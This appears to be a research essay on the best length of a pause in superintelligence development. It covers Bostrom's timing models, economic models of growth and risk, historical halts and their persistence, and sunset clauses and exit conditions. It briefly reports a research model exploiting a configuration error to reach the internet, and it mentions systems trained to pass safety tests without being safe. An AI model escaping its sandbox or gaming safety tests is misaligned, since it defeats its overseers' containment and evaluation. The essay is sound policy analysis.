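Nearly half the risk disappears in the first 16 months, while the next five years remove only about another eighth of the original amount. The best pauses are therefore usually short. If the system already exists, the best pause in Bostrom's model is 1.3 years for an initial risk of either 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. In a version where people also choose how fast to go through Phase 1, they often do best to follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", hurrying to reach the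 period of rapid safety progress sooner and then pausing.

The pauses of 1.3 and 6.3 years end exactly when Bostrom assumed that progress would slow. They show that a short, late pause is best if safety research has a burst of success followed by a long decline, but they are not evidence that research will follow this pattern. The best schedule could be very different if the hardest problems take years of work on the finished system, or if researchers could solve them just as well beforehand.

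The model also assumes that the system can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it. But developers would have to keep it running while they studied it, and it might escape or be stolen. The longer a late pause lasted, the greater this risk would be. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop long before Phase 2.

Bostrom has other reasons for keeping the late pause short. He thinks systems close to superintelligence would probably make the world more dangerous at first, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce, while new medicines would take years to go through trials and reach most people. If deaths from other causes doubled during Phase 2, the best pause for an initial risk of 80% would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. He would favour waiting much longer if effective treatments for ageing arrived first. In his example, if age-related decline slowed by 90% within five years, people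 could wait 50 years at less risk to themselves than they face in ten years today.

A short pause also leaves less time for entrenchment. If a pause has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanent, the risk is about 1.3% for a 16-month pause and roughly 10% for a ten-year one. Anyone worried about permanence therefore has a reason to time the pause for when each month does the most good, even if they reject the rest of Bostrom's argument.

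### What testing adds

Bostrom's most elaborate model also includes safety tests. When Phase 2 begins, people don't know how dangerous the system is, and they consider a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of catastrophe equally likely. They run a test every time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing the test equals its risk of catastrophe, so one with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

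These tests can distinguish a very dangerous system from a fairly safe one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Before any test, people estimate the risk at 50%, the average of the seven possibilities. If they ran a test straight away, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. They update the estimate after each test and launch once it is low enough.

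Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they raise the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they cut the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, although the risk at launch rises from 15% to 17%. People are better off in both cases because they wait longest for the systems that look most dangerous. Across his eight scenarios, the gain in expected value is between 0.06% and 3.6%. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that real tests might also help researchers decide what to work on next.

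A pause that lasts until the test results look good enough has no automatic end, and the officials who run it can always ask for another test.

### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom's paper drew strong criticism, most of it about whose interests he counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objected that Bostrom, who had become known for his concern for future generations, was now leaving them out. Bostrom states this limitation openly, but Häggström called the statement "a kind of deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless policy based on the paper by saying he had only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later.

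When commenters made similar criticisms, Bostrom replied that he would not defend the view he examined as correct, all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible combination of moral views and that it was useful to study the parts separately. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but as one commenter pointed out, the paper also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. The analogy works only for someone who leaves future generations out, because a patient who dies on the operating table does not prevent everyone else's descendants from being born.

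Even a modest concern for future people lengthens the best delay. A commenter reran Bostrom's first timing model, assuming people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. The other launch dates in that table also became at least four years later. The delay grows so much because life expectancy falls slowly as people wait past the date that maximizes it, while the risk of extinction keeps dropping quickly.

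Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live instead of what they want. He suspects most ordinary people would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Jan Kulveit, a commenter, added that the calculation leaves out things people want, such as for the world not to end, and that the comparison to surgery ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He had also considered people's concern for their families, and thought it might roughly cancel out because people care about their elderly parents as well as their children.

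Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. This is close to Ord's view, and it adds another reason to wait. Bostrom's formula does not include the time it takes to consult billions of people.

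Another commenter noted that the go/no-go calculation does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would think it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet for anyone who cares about future generations, that would be better than a 97% risk to everyone, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that choosing who dies by lottery might be wrong for reasons unrelated to its results, and that it would produce very unequal outcomes. Those are reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't make a 97% risk to everyone any better.

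The benefits might also go to only a few people. Commenters asked why Bostrom assumed that everyone would receive the longer life. If only one person in ten did, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the threshold would fall to about 25%. Others pointed out that a superintelligence loyal to a few powerful people could make everyone else worse off than dead, which Bostrom's calculations don't include.

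Several commenters asked why Bostrom treats superintelligence as the main route to longer lives, when people could also invest in research on ageing or in preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that success in either would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought that too few people would choose preservation and that research on ageing had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed that research up. An advocate of pausing could therefore make a long wait much less harmful by spending heavily on medicine during it.

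### Growth and the risk worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. In his simplest model, the society should stop when the extra growth is no longer worth the danger to life.

To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the ratio is about six. He shows that the society should keep running the AI until this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it should continue until the ratio rises from six to ten. With a 2% risk, it should shut the AI down at once, because the ratio is already above the target of five.

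How long it takes to reach ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, which economists call log utility, the society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough to limit how much wellbeing consumption can provide, the society should be far more cautious. In one such case, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% total risk of extinction. Jones found that these societies stay cautious even if AI would make consumption infinite, because infinite consumption adds only a limited amount of wellbeing.

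Longer lives are the exception because, as Jones points out, extra years of life are "in the same units" as extinction risk and lose value more slowly than extra consumption. If AI greatly reduces mortality, people may accept a large extinction risk even when they care a lot about the future. This explains much of the difference between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's bold ones. People may have a strong reason to hurry if they expect AI to stop them ageing, but little reason if they expect it only to make them rich.

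Jones's simple model has no safety research, so the technology gets no safer after a society stops. In this model, a yearly risk of 2% is a reason to stop for good. If researchers could lower the risk to 1%, the same figures would support pausing and then restarting. Jones says the two risk levels are "completely made up" and that he chose them to illustrate the trade-off.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) goes further in favour of growth. According to Jones, Aschenbrenner assumes that existential risk rises with total consumption and falls as people spend more on reducing it. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious danger but too poor to spend enough on safety. Richer people value staying alive more, so they would spend more on safety. Faster growth could therefore raise the risk for a while but make humanity more likely to survive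 in the long run, because it would end the dangerous period sooner. In later work, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster progress also reduces risk by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology.

Moving faster reduces dangers that build up with time. Suppose humanity has to pass through ten stages of technology, spends ten years in each, and faces a 1% yearly risk throughout. The total risk is about 63%, and going twice as fast would cut it to 39%. But if each new stage instead brings a one-off risk of 5%, the total is about 40% at any speed. And if going faster leaves less time to make each stage safe, speed adds to the danger.

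Aschenbrenner's argument therefore works better against a general slowdown than against a pause on one technology. If governments halt only the technology with the highest transition risk, the rest of the economy can keep growing, and people can spend some of the extra wealth on making that technology safe. The argument is stronger against halting superintelligence if, as Bostrom expects, other dangers are growing and superintelligence would be the best protection against them.

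Rising wealth is not always a reason to move faster, either. Jones describes earlier work in which he found that a society might do best to slow its growth as it got richer, or to direct more of its research towards saving lives. Richer people value life more, which leads Aschenbrenner's society to spend on safety but can lead Jones's to give up further growth.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

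The best length for a pause depends mainly on how dangerous a launch would be now, how quickly research could make it safer, how likely another catastrophe is in the meantime, and how likely the pause is to become permanent. It also depends on whether future generations count and on what people would gain from a successful launch. In these models, assumptions that seem reasonable can support anything from an immediate launch to a wait of several decades.

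Ordinary death rates are well known, though Bostrom's constant 2.5% does not match them. Nobody has measured any of the four main risks and rates. The 0.1% yearly background risk is an assumption from the Stern Review, and the transition risks in the examples are guesses. Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on his numbers. He meant the formal models to illustrate patterns, such as why slow and fast safety progress can both favour an early launch.

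The rate of safety progress is especially hard to estimate because a halt may change it. A pause could give researchers time to catch up, or it could reduce the funding for their work. If an overhang built up, launching could even become more dangerous, and Bostrom's and Binder's formulas would then give no reason to wait. Advocates of a long pause therefore need a research plan as well as a ban, with some way to tell after a few years whether the risk is falling.

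Governments have halted technologies before, so entrenchment risk is the only quantity on the list with any direct historical evidence. In the maxipok example, a yearly risk of 0.1% would justify a pause of more than 20 years, and a yearly risk of 3% would rule one out. Even a rough estimate from past halts could therefore help decide whether a long pause is worth the risk.

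## Do temporary halts end? The historical record

Scientists, governments and companies have all stopped dangerous research and later restarted it. Four well-documented halts lasted between 11 days and just over three years. By contrast, laws that American voters narrowly pass are usually still in force a century later. Estimates of the risk that a pause becomes entrenched therefore depend heavily on whether it would behave more like a research moratorium or a law.

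### Scientists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a dangerous modified organism might escape from a laboratory. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues, including James Watson and David Baltimore, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote an open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they wanted a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards and scientists had worked out how to contain them. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, which the library calls the first in the history of science.

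In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues set a modest condition for ending the halt. They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions", but they did not ask for proof that the work was safe.

The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about seven months after the letter appeared. About 150 scientists from different countries attended, along with lawyers. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they met to review the research and discuss how to deal with its potential biohazards. They drew up guidelines for future work, and research resumed.

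The people who had called this halt wanted to go back to work. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique, signed the letter. Scientists could end the moratorium by agreeing among themselves, since there was no law to repeal, and a conference could meet their condition for resuming work within months. Barnett worried about a much stricter condition for AI, proof of safety.

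The same features make the moratorium a poor guide to a long halt. It covered only certain experiments, and scientists kept to it for seven months with a conference already planned. Nobody knows whether they would have observed it for ten years, or whether restarting would have been harder if governments had written it into law.

### A government that stopped paying

In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism new abilities, for example by making a virus spread more easily, to study how it might evolve. On 17 October 2014 the US government paused funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. The National Institutes of Health's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) gives the official dates and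 scope. According to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies*, the government acted after safety incidents at federal research facilities and meant the pause to be temporary.

During the pause, officials assessed the benefits and risks of the research. On 9 January 2017 the government published guidance on how its departments should review such projects. The Department of Health and Human Services issued its own review framework on 19 December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, after three years and two months.

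During the last eleven months of the pause, the government had recommended the kind of review it wanted but had not put one in place. Nearly a third of the pause therefore came after officials had settled the main question. The delay did no obvious harm, but it shows how a halt can outlast the debate that justified it even when nobody is trying to prolong it. It could have been much longer if the problem had been less urgent or the department had had other priorities.

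After the pause, researchers faced a new framework instead of the rules of 2014. A multidisciplinary panel had to review any project likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent and that could spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death. The framework covered any such pathogen, while the pause had covered only three kinds of virus. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that some scientists planned to resume their experiments. But Grens reported in *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* that only a few laboratories would receive funding.

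The halt went about as well as an advocate of pausing could hope, since the government stopped, thought about the problem and restarted with more protection than before. Officials kept part of the restriction, a review of individual projects, when they lifted the halt. Under maxipok, that would matter only if the review kept humanity from ever developing something it needed, which is very unlikely.

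The pause also applied only to American federal money, so scientists with other funding, or in other countries, could carry on. This made the pause less protective, but it also meant that the knowledge and skills would have survived if Washington had never lifted it.

### Companies that restarted within weeks

AI companies have ended their own pauses even faster. OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its security, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security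 overhaul* (2026). The September pause lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Its competitor Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 30 November). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. He called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

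| Halt | What prompted it | Who could lift it | Length | What ended it | Did work resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fear that modified organisms might be dangerous | Scientists, by agreement | About 7 months | Guidelines from the Asilomar conference | Yes, under the guidelines |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Safety incidents at federal facilities | The US government | 3 years 2 months | A new system of review | Yes, for projects that passed review |
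| OpenAI, summer 2026 | A security breach and signs that a new model could be dangerous | The company | 2 weeks | Stronger security and monitoring | Yes, but the largest run was still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model that reached the internet | The company | 11 days | Security tests and repairs | Yes |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | A decision to raise safety standards | The company | At least 6 weeks planned | Not yet over on 30 November | Not yet |

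In each company, the managers who stopped the work could restart it as soon as they were satisfied, and they knew competitors were still working. Bostrom expects a pause to end by itself under these conditions. The more likely mistake then is to restart too soon. The company pauses show that a developer can stop training for a few weeks and start again, but they are almost no help in predicting how a government would behave after stopping a whole industry for ten years.

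### Laws that stay on the books

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford University, measured how long political decisions last. He compared measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. Simply counting how many laws survive would not have worked, because popular measures pass more easily and also last longer. *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces his paper's abstract.

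Suppose one measure wins 50.5% of the vote and another wins 49.5%. Voters want the two about equally, and a little bad weather or a better advertisement could have reversed either result. If the first measure is much more likely to be in force decades later, passing the vote probably caused the difference. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in later outcomes at the threshold for passing.

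Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass. He found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed at a later attempt in the first few years or decades, but few did after that.

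He checked whether laws survived only because they were too trivial to repeal. He rated each policy's impact himself and also used official forecasts of its effect on public finances, but neither measure predicted how long a policy lasted. When he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect grew, because states often remove such laws from the books. He found similar persistence across political topics and in smaller samples of congressional laws, state legislation and referendums in other countries.

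Barnett and Bostrom both worried that changed attitudes would keep a halt in place. But Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds because a policy had passed, or that policies built up their own support. His data best fitted the explanation that people pay unusual attention to an issue around the time of a vote and then stop thinking about it. He concluded that many policies are in place, or not, "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences".

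If he is right, a halt can last for decades without a taboo or a police state. It may be enough that most people have moved on and nobody with power is willing to work for repeal. This is also some of the best evidence for the claim critics most need, that a halt can outlast the reasons for it.

A halt on a valuable technology might attract more attention than most laws, however. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted somewhat less when they could be expected to gain interest after the vote, directly affected more people, or had more news coverage beforehand. A company that expected to earn billions from a banned product would keep lobbying, while few people would work to lift a ban on an obscure laboratory method whose benefits were uncertain and spread over everyone. On this evidence, the obscure method is more likely to stay banned.

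Some policies are also easier to compromise on. In Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and Freitas-Groff saw a similar pattern with taxes. If the same holds for halts, governments may be more likely to relax a halt they can adjust by degrees than one they must either keep or abolish.

Decisions against a pause are also subject to inertia. More than 60% of the measures that narrowly failed were not in force a century later. This record suggests that a lost vote can settle a matter for a very long time, which weakens the argument that a government can safely reject a pause today because it can always impose one when the danger becomes clearer. Critics who cite Freitas-Groff to argue that a pause would be hard to lift therefore have to accept that one might be hard to impose after an early defeat.

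His policies differ from a pause because most governments that pass an ordinary law hope to keep it, and many of the laws that survived probably did so because people still liked them. Once a pause has served its purpose, its sponsors have a reason to lift it, and some may have promised to. The share of ordinary laws still in force therefore probably overstates the share of pauses that would outlast their purpose.

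Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as still in force if some version of it was. A review system that replaced a ban might therefore count as the ban surviving, even though researchers could work again. He had too few examples of any one kind of policy to say whether narrow categories, such as halts on technology, behave differently from the rest.

### From survival to a yearly risk

The four completed halts lasted about 3.8 years in total, and none became permanent. This is very little experience from which to judge the risk. If each year of a halt had carried a 17% chance of permanence, there would still have been about a one in two chance that all four ended. Even at 54% a year, the chance would have been about one in twenty.

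In the maxipok example, a pause stopped being worthwhile once entrenchment risk passed about 2.5% a year. Being 95% confident that the real risk is lower would take about 120 years of observed halts, with none becoming permanent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such years. These calculations assume that every halt carries the same yearly risk and that the halts in the sample are typical.

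Ordinary laws give much higher figures. Suppose a government imposes a pause through a law with no end date and intends to lift it after ten years. If the pause were as persistent as a narrowly passed referendum, it would have nearly an 80% chance of still being in force a century later. If we count a pause that lasts a century as permanent, and assume the risk is the same in each of the ten planned years, the entrenchment risk is about 15% a year.

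This is probably too high, even for someone who expects a pause to behave like a law. Many states eventually passed measures that had first failed, and some governments that decline to pause now will likewise impose a similar halt later. If the alternative to a pause is years of further development, during which governments could still impose a halt, the pause accounts for only the extra 40 percentage points, which gives about 5% a year.

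Under maxipok, repeal can also come far more than a century later. If 80% of laws survive a century, states repeal them at an average rate of about 0.22% a year. At that rate, about 11% would last a thousand years and practically none would last ten thousand. But a catastrophe could come before repeal. With the Stern Review's background risk of 0.1% a year, repeal would come first about 69% of the time. The other 31% of the time, the halt would in effect be permanent. Spread over the ten planned years, that is a little under a 4% risk of permanence a year.

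| How a ten-year pause might behave | Chance that it becomes permanent | Entrenchment risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Like a research moratorium or company pause | None of four did | Unknown, possibly close to zero |
| Like a narrowly passed law, if permanent means lasting until another catastrophe | 31% | Just under 4% |
| Like a narrowly passed law, counting only the difference the vote makes after a century | 40% | About 5% |
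| Like a narrowly passed law, if permanent means in force after a century | 80% | About 15% |

The historical record can therefore support estimates of entrenchment risk from almost zero to about 15% a year. In the maxipok example, the lowest estimate justifies a 29-year pause and the highest justifies none. The record matters most to people with moderate estimates of danger and progress. The figures based on laws matter less to people who expect very rapid safety research or think that launching now would almost certainly be fatal, because the earlier examples justified a pause for them even at close to 15% a year.

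The 31% calculation also assumes that repeal continues at the same average rate for ever. But Freitas-Groff found that the effect of a vote faded fastest in the early decades and much more slowly afterwards. He expected the effect after 200 years to be well above the 16 percentage points he would have predicted if it had faded as much in the second century as in the first. A few laws might never be repealed if laws become steadily safer from repeal as they age, whereas a constant risk per century would eventually lead to the repeal of all of them. A hundred years of data cannot settle which is true.

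### What the past cannot settle

People tend to remember a halt as a pause if it ended. If a temporary measure became permanent, later writers may call it a ban and leave it out of lists of moratoria. Famous pauses therefore make halts look easier to end than they are. The sample of laws has the opposite bias, because it consists mostly of measures that nobody promised to lift. The true risk that a typical pause becomes permanent probably lies between the rates in these two groups, but that range is wide.

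A worldwide pause would also face different pressures to end. Companies that stopped training had competitors, and the American funding pause left other countries free to continue. A government that bans a technology while its neighbours use it can see what its own citizens are missing, and may fear falling behind. Under a strictly enforced global ban, no country would have that example or that competition, and each might wait for the others to propose lifting it.

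Of these cases, the recombinant DNA moratorium came closest to a global halt, since scientists everywhere observed it. But it covered only two types of experiment, lasted seven months and depended on a small community whose members largely knew each other. No one has ever enforced a worldwide halt on a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity or computers. Advanced AI would be another.

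It is unclear whether this gap in the record should raise or lower an estimate. A ban on a general-purpose technology would deprive far more people of benefits than a ban on a few virus experiments, so there would be more pressure to lift it. Freitas-Groff's finding that policies affecting more people are somewhat less persistent supports this. But such a ban would also need more inspectors and rules, and the officials who ran it might resist losing their jobs. None of the research halts created a permanent enforcement agency, so they offer no evidence about how strong that resistance would be.

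Short halts also cannot show whether a field could recover from a long one. After three years, virologists still had their training, and some were ready to resume at once. After thirty years, most of the people who had worked on a banned technology would have retired, and universities might no longer teach it. Freitas-Groff recorded whether laws were still in force, not whether the activities they had prohibited resumed after repeal. A government might lift a pause and find that nobody could do the work. This would not usually be permanent, since people could relearn the subject from published research, but the delay would prolong humanity's exposure to other risks.

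A better estimate would start from a list of every halt whose sponsors described it as temporary at the start, including those still in force. Researchers could follow each one to its end, or to the present, and record when the original reason for it disappeared. The time between that date and repeal would show how long halts outlast their purpose. Survival analysis can include unfinished cases, so researchers would not have to wait for every halt to end. Even then, a dozen ten-year halts would be barely enough to test a figure of 2.5% a year, and they would provide little evidence about a halt enforced everywhere at once.

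Until someone does this work, a person judging a proposal can ask which part of the record it resembles. A pause by one company, or by a country with active rivals, belongs near the low end of the range. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares drafted looks more like a law, because it has no end date. But governments and companies would watch such a treaty far more closely than voters watch an old state referendum, and Freitas-Groff's results suggest that this attention would make it somewhat easier to end. Someone could reasonably estimate its entrenchment risk at 1% a year or at 10%, and the record of past halts wouldn't rule out either figure.

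## Whether a halt can be designed to end

Governments might lower the risk that a halt becomes entrenched by designing it to be easy to end, but the measures that make a halt hold also tend to make it hard to lift. Without inspectors and penalties, rivals will break a halt and developers will resume before the technology is safe. Strict worldwide enforcement prevents this, but it also removes the competition that might otherwise end the halt.

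How strict a halt should be depends on whether it would be worse for the halt to collapse or to become permanent. Suppose, as in an earlier maxipok example, that humanity needs the technology to reach maturity and that a pause would cut transition risk from 20% to 10%. A pause that works gives a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome. If it collapses before researchers achieve anything, the chance is 80%, the same as launching immediately. If it becomes permanent, the chance is zero. Compared with a pause that works, permanence loses 90 percentage points and collapse loses 10, so it is worth accepting a fair amount of extra risk of collapse to avoid a little risk of permanence. But for someone who puts the transition risk at 95% and thinks a pause could halve it, the two failures are almost equally bad, because a collapse would leave only a 5% chance of success. That person has good reason to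 want a much stricter halt.

### Three forms of pause

In the loosest form of pause that Bostrom considers, a company that is ahead of its competitors uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause ends when one of them catches up. This needs no new law or agency. If the danger is very clear, the competitor might agree to stop too, perhaps after some nudging from its government. But the pause can't last much longer than the lead, which Bostrom, like Amodei, puts at only a few months in AI. Even the shorter of the late pauses that were optimal in his model, 1.3 years, is longer than that.

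A government moratorium can last longer because it binds every developer in the country. Bostrom thinks it is also more likely to stay in place too long and raises the risk of leaders using AI to seize power in their own country. A government could instead allow development whenever a system meets safety standards. He considers this better in theory but doubts that officials could specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

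A moratorium in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, so some people want an international prohibition. A prohibition that covered military systems and that inspectors could verify might avoid some dangers of a national moratorium that exempts the armed forces. But Bostrom thinks strict enforcement would make the prohibition more likely to become permanent, and loose enforcement would drive the work elsewhere.

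Bostrom also describes a narrower agreement. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced as they neared dangerous systems, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Two governments could end such an agreement more easily than a hundred could, but it would hold only while no third country was close behind.

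### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) explains that this puts the burden of persuasion on those who want to keep the law. Inattention seems to keep many of the laws Freitas-Groff studied in force, but it would cause a law with a sunset clause to expire.

Suppose researchers have made a technology safe, but legislators are so cautious that they still renew the halt four times out of five. With a vote every two years, the halt has about an 11% chance of surviving another 20 years. If it had no expiry date and legislators repealed it only as often as American states repeal narrowly passed laws, its chance would be about 96%.

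Frequent votes can also end a halt too early. If deadlock has a 10% chance of preventing renewal each time, a halt with a vote every two years has only about a two-in-three chance of lasting ten years. Legislators could vote less often, but an unneeded halt would then last longer.

Congress has sometimes renewed temporary laws almost automatically. When provisions of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, expired in 2015, Congress restored them within days. In 2012 it made many temporary tax breaks permanent. But the federal ban on assault weapons lapsed, and attempts to reinstate it failed. Sunset clauses work well against bans that persist through neglect, but much less well against bans that persist through stigma, because a public that still fears a technology will want its representatives to renew the ban.

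Legislatures may also tire of the reviews. Between 1976 and 1982, 36 American states adopted laws under which government agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney found that 12 states had dropped the reviews because they took too much time and money, drew pressure from lobbyists, and closed fewer agencies than expected.

An expiry date may make a halt easier to pass. Fagan and Bilgel, whose work Underhill and Ayres review, examined 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. About 13% of the bills with expiry dates became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. The two groups may differ in other ways, but Fagan and Bilgel's model suggested that adding an expiry date raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60%.

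Underhill and Ayres's own experiment was less encouraging. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients, some with sunset clauses and some without. The clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Legislators might react differently, but advocates of a pause can't assume that promising an end date will win over their opponents.

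An expiry date might be most useful for a halt that follows an accident. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021) argues that laws passed after a financial crisis are hazardous because legislators know little about its causes and the laws are hard to change. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes the legal scholar Roberta Romano's proposal to combine sunset clauses with a dedicated review after the panic has passed. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* discusses a US rule that would have automatically cancelled regulations that agencies failed to review in time. The rule never took effect, but under a similar one, a halt on a lethal technology could lapse because the agency lacked the staff to review it, regardless of the halt's merits.

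### Exit conditions

Legislators could instead make the end of a halt depend on evidence. Underhill and Ayres suggest conditional sunsets, in which a law lapses unless an evaluation shows that it works. If the evaluation is favourable, the law either continues automatically or needs another vote to renew it. A government that halts a technology must similarly decide what happens once researchers meet the safety condition. If officials are then allowed but not required to lift the halt, inaction prolongs it, as under Ord's moratorium. If the halt ends automatically, a flawed test could let a dangerous technology through without anyone deciding to release it.

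Many proposed conditions are vague. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would keep a global moratorium until the field reached "justified confidence" that development could resume without catastrophic risk, and warns that this might take decades of research. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers asked AI companies to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. Neither phrase specifies who decides or what evidence would be enough.

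A condition for ending a pause would be clearer if it were based on named tests. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities, and points out that earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to test results. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. If a pause begins because a system fails a test, the pause could end when a revised system passes. But developers might then train systems to pass without making them safe, and a system can be dangerous in ways that nobody thought to test.

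Researchers might never meet a strict condition, which was Barnett's worry about demanding proof of safety. Legislators could combine the condition with a date. If researchers have not met it by then, legislators would vote on whether to keep the condition, change it or end the halt. They might still keep renewing the halt forever, but they would have to do so openly and could not point to a standard that no one can meet.

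### Research during the halt

Researchers are unlikely to meet an exit condition unless they keep working on safety during the halt. Continued research also trains people who could restart the technology. MIRI's proposed agreement would leave current, safe AI applications available, so some skills and equipment would probably survive.

Deciding which research to allow is hard. If the rules permit work on the most advanced systems, companies can describe almost anything as safety research. If the rules forbid it, researchers can study only weaker systems, though Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come from studying a finished system. As a compromise, the rules could let a few supervised laboratories study advanced systems, but this would bring back the danger of enforcers keeping the technology for themselves.

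A deadline alone may not produce the research. John Finn's study of antiterrorism laws, cited by Underhill and Ayres, found that sunset clauses improved deliberation only modestly. When Congress passed the assault weapons ban, it ordered the Attorney General to study the ban's effect on violent crime during its ten-year term. A law imposing a pause could similarly set aside money for safety research and require published results before each vote.

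### Who may restart

Giving several bodies the power to restart work makes it harder for one cautious institution to postpone a launch forever. But if any one of them can restart alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper.

Suppose, for example, that five regulators judge whether a technology is safe, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

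| Rule for restarting | Chance of restarting when the technology is dangerous | Chance of keeping the halt when the technology is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one regulator can restart | 41% | Less than 0.01% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | Less than 0.01% | 41% |

A majority rule does well on both counts because mistakes tend to cancel out. But real regulators would probably read the same reports and share blind spots. If they all made the same mistakes, every rule in the table would be wrong 10% of the time.

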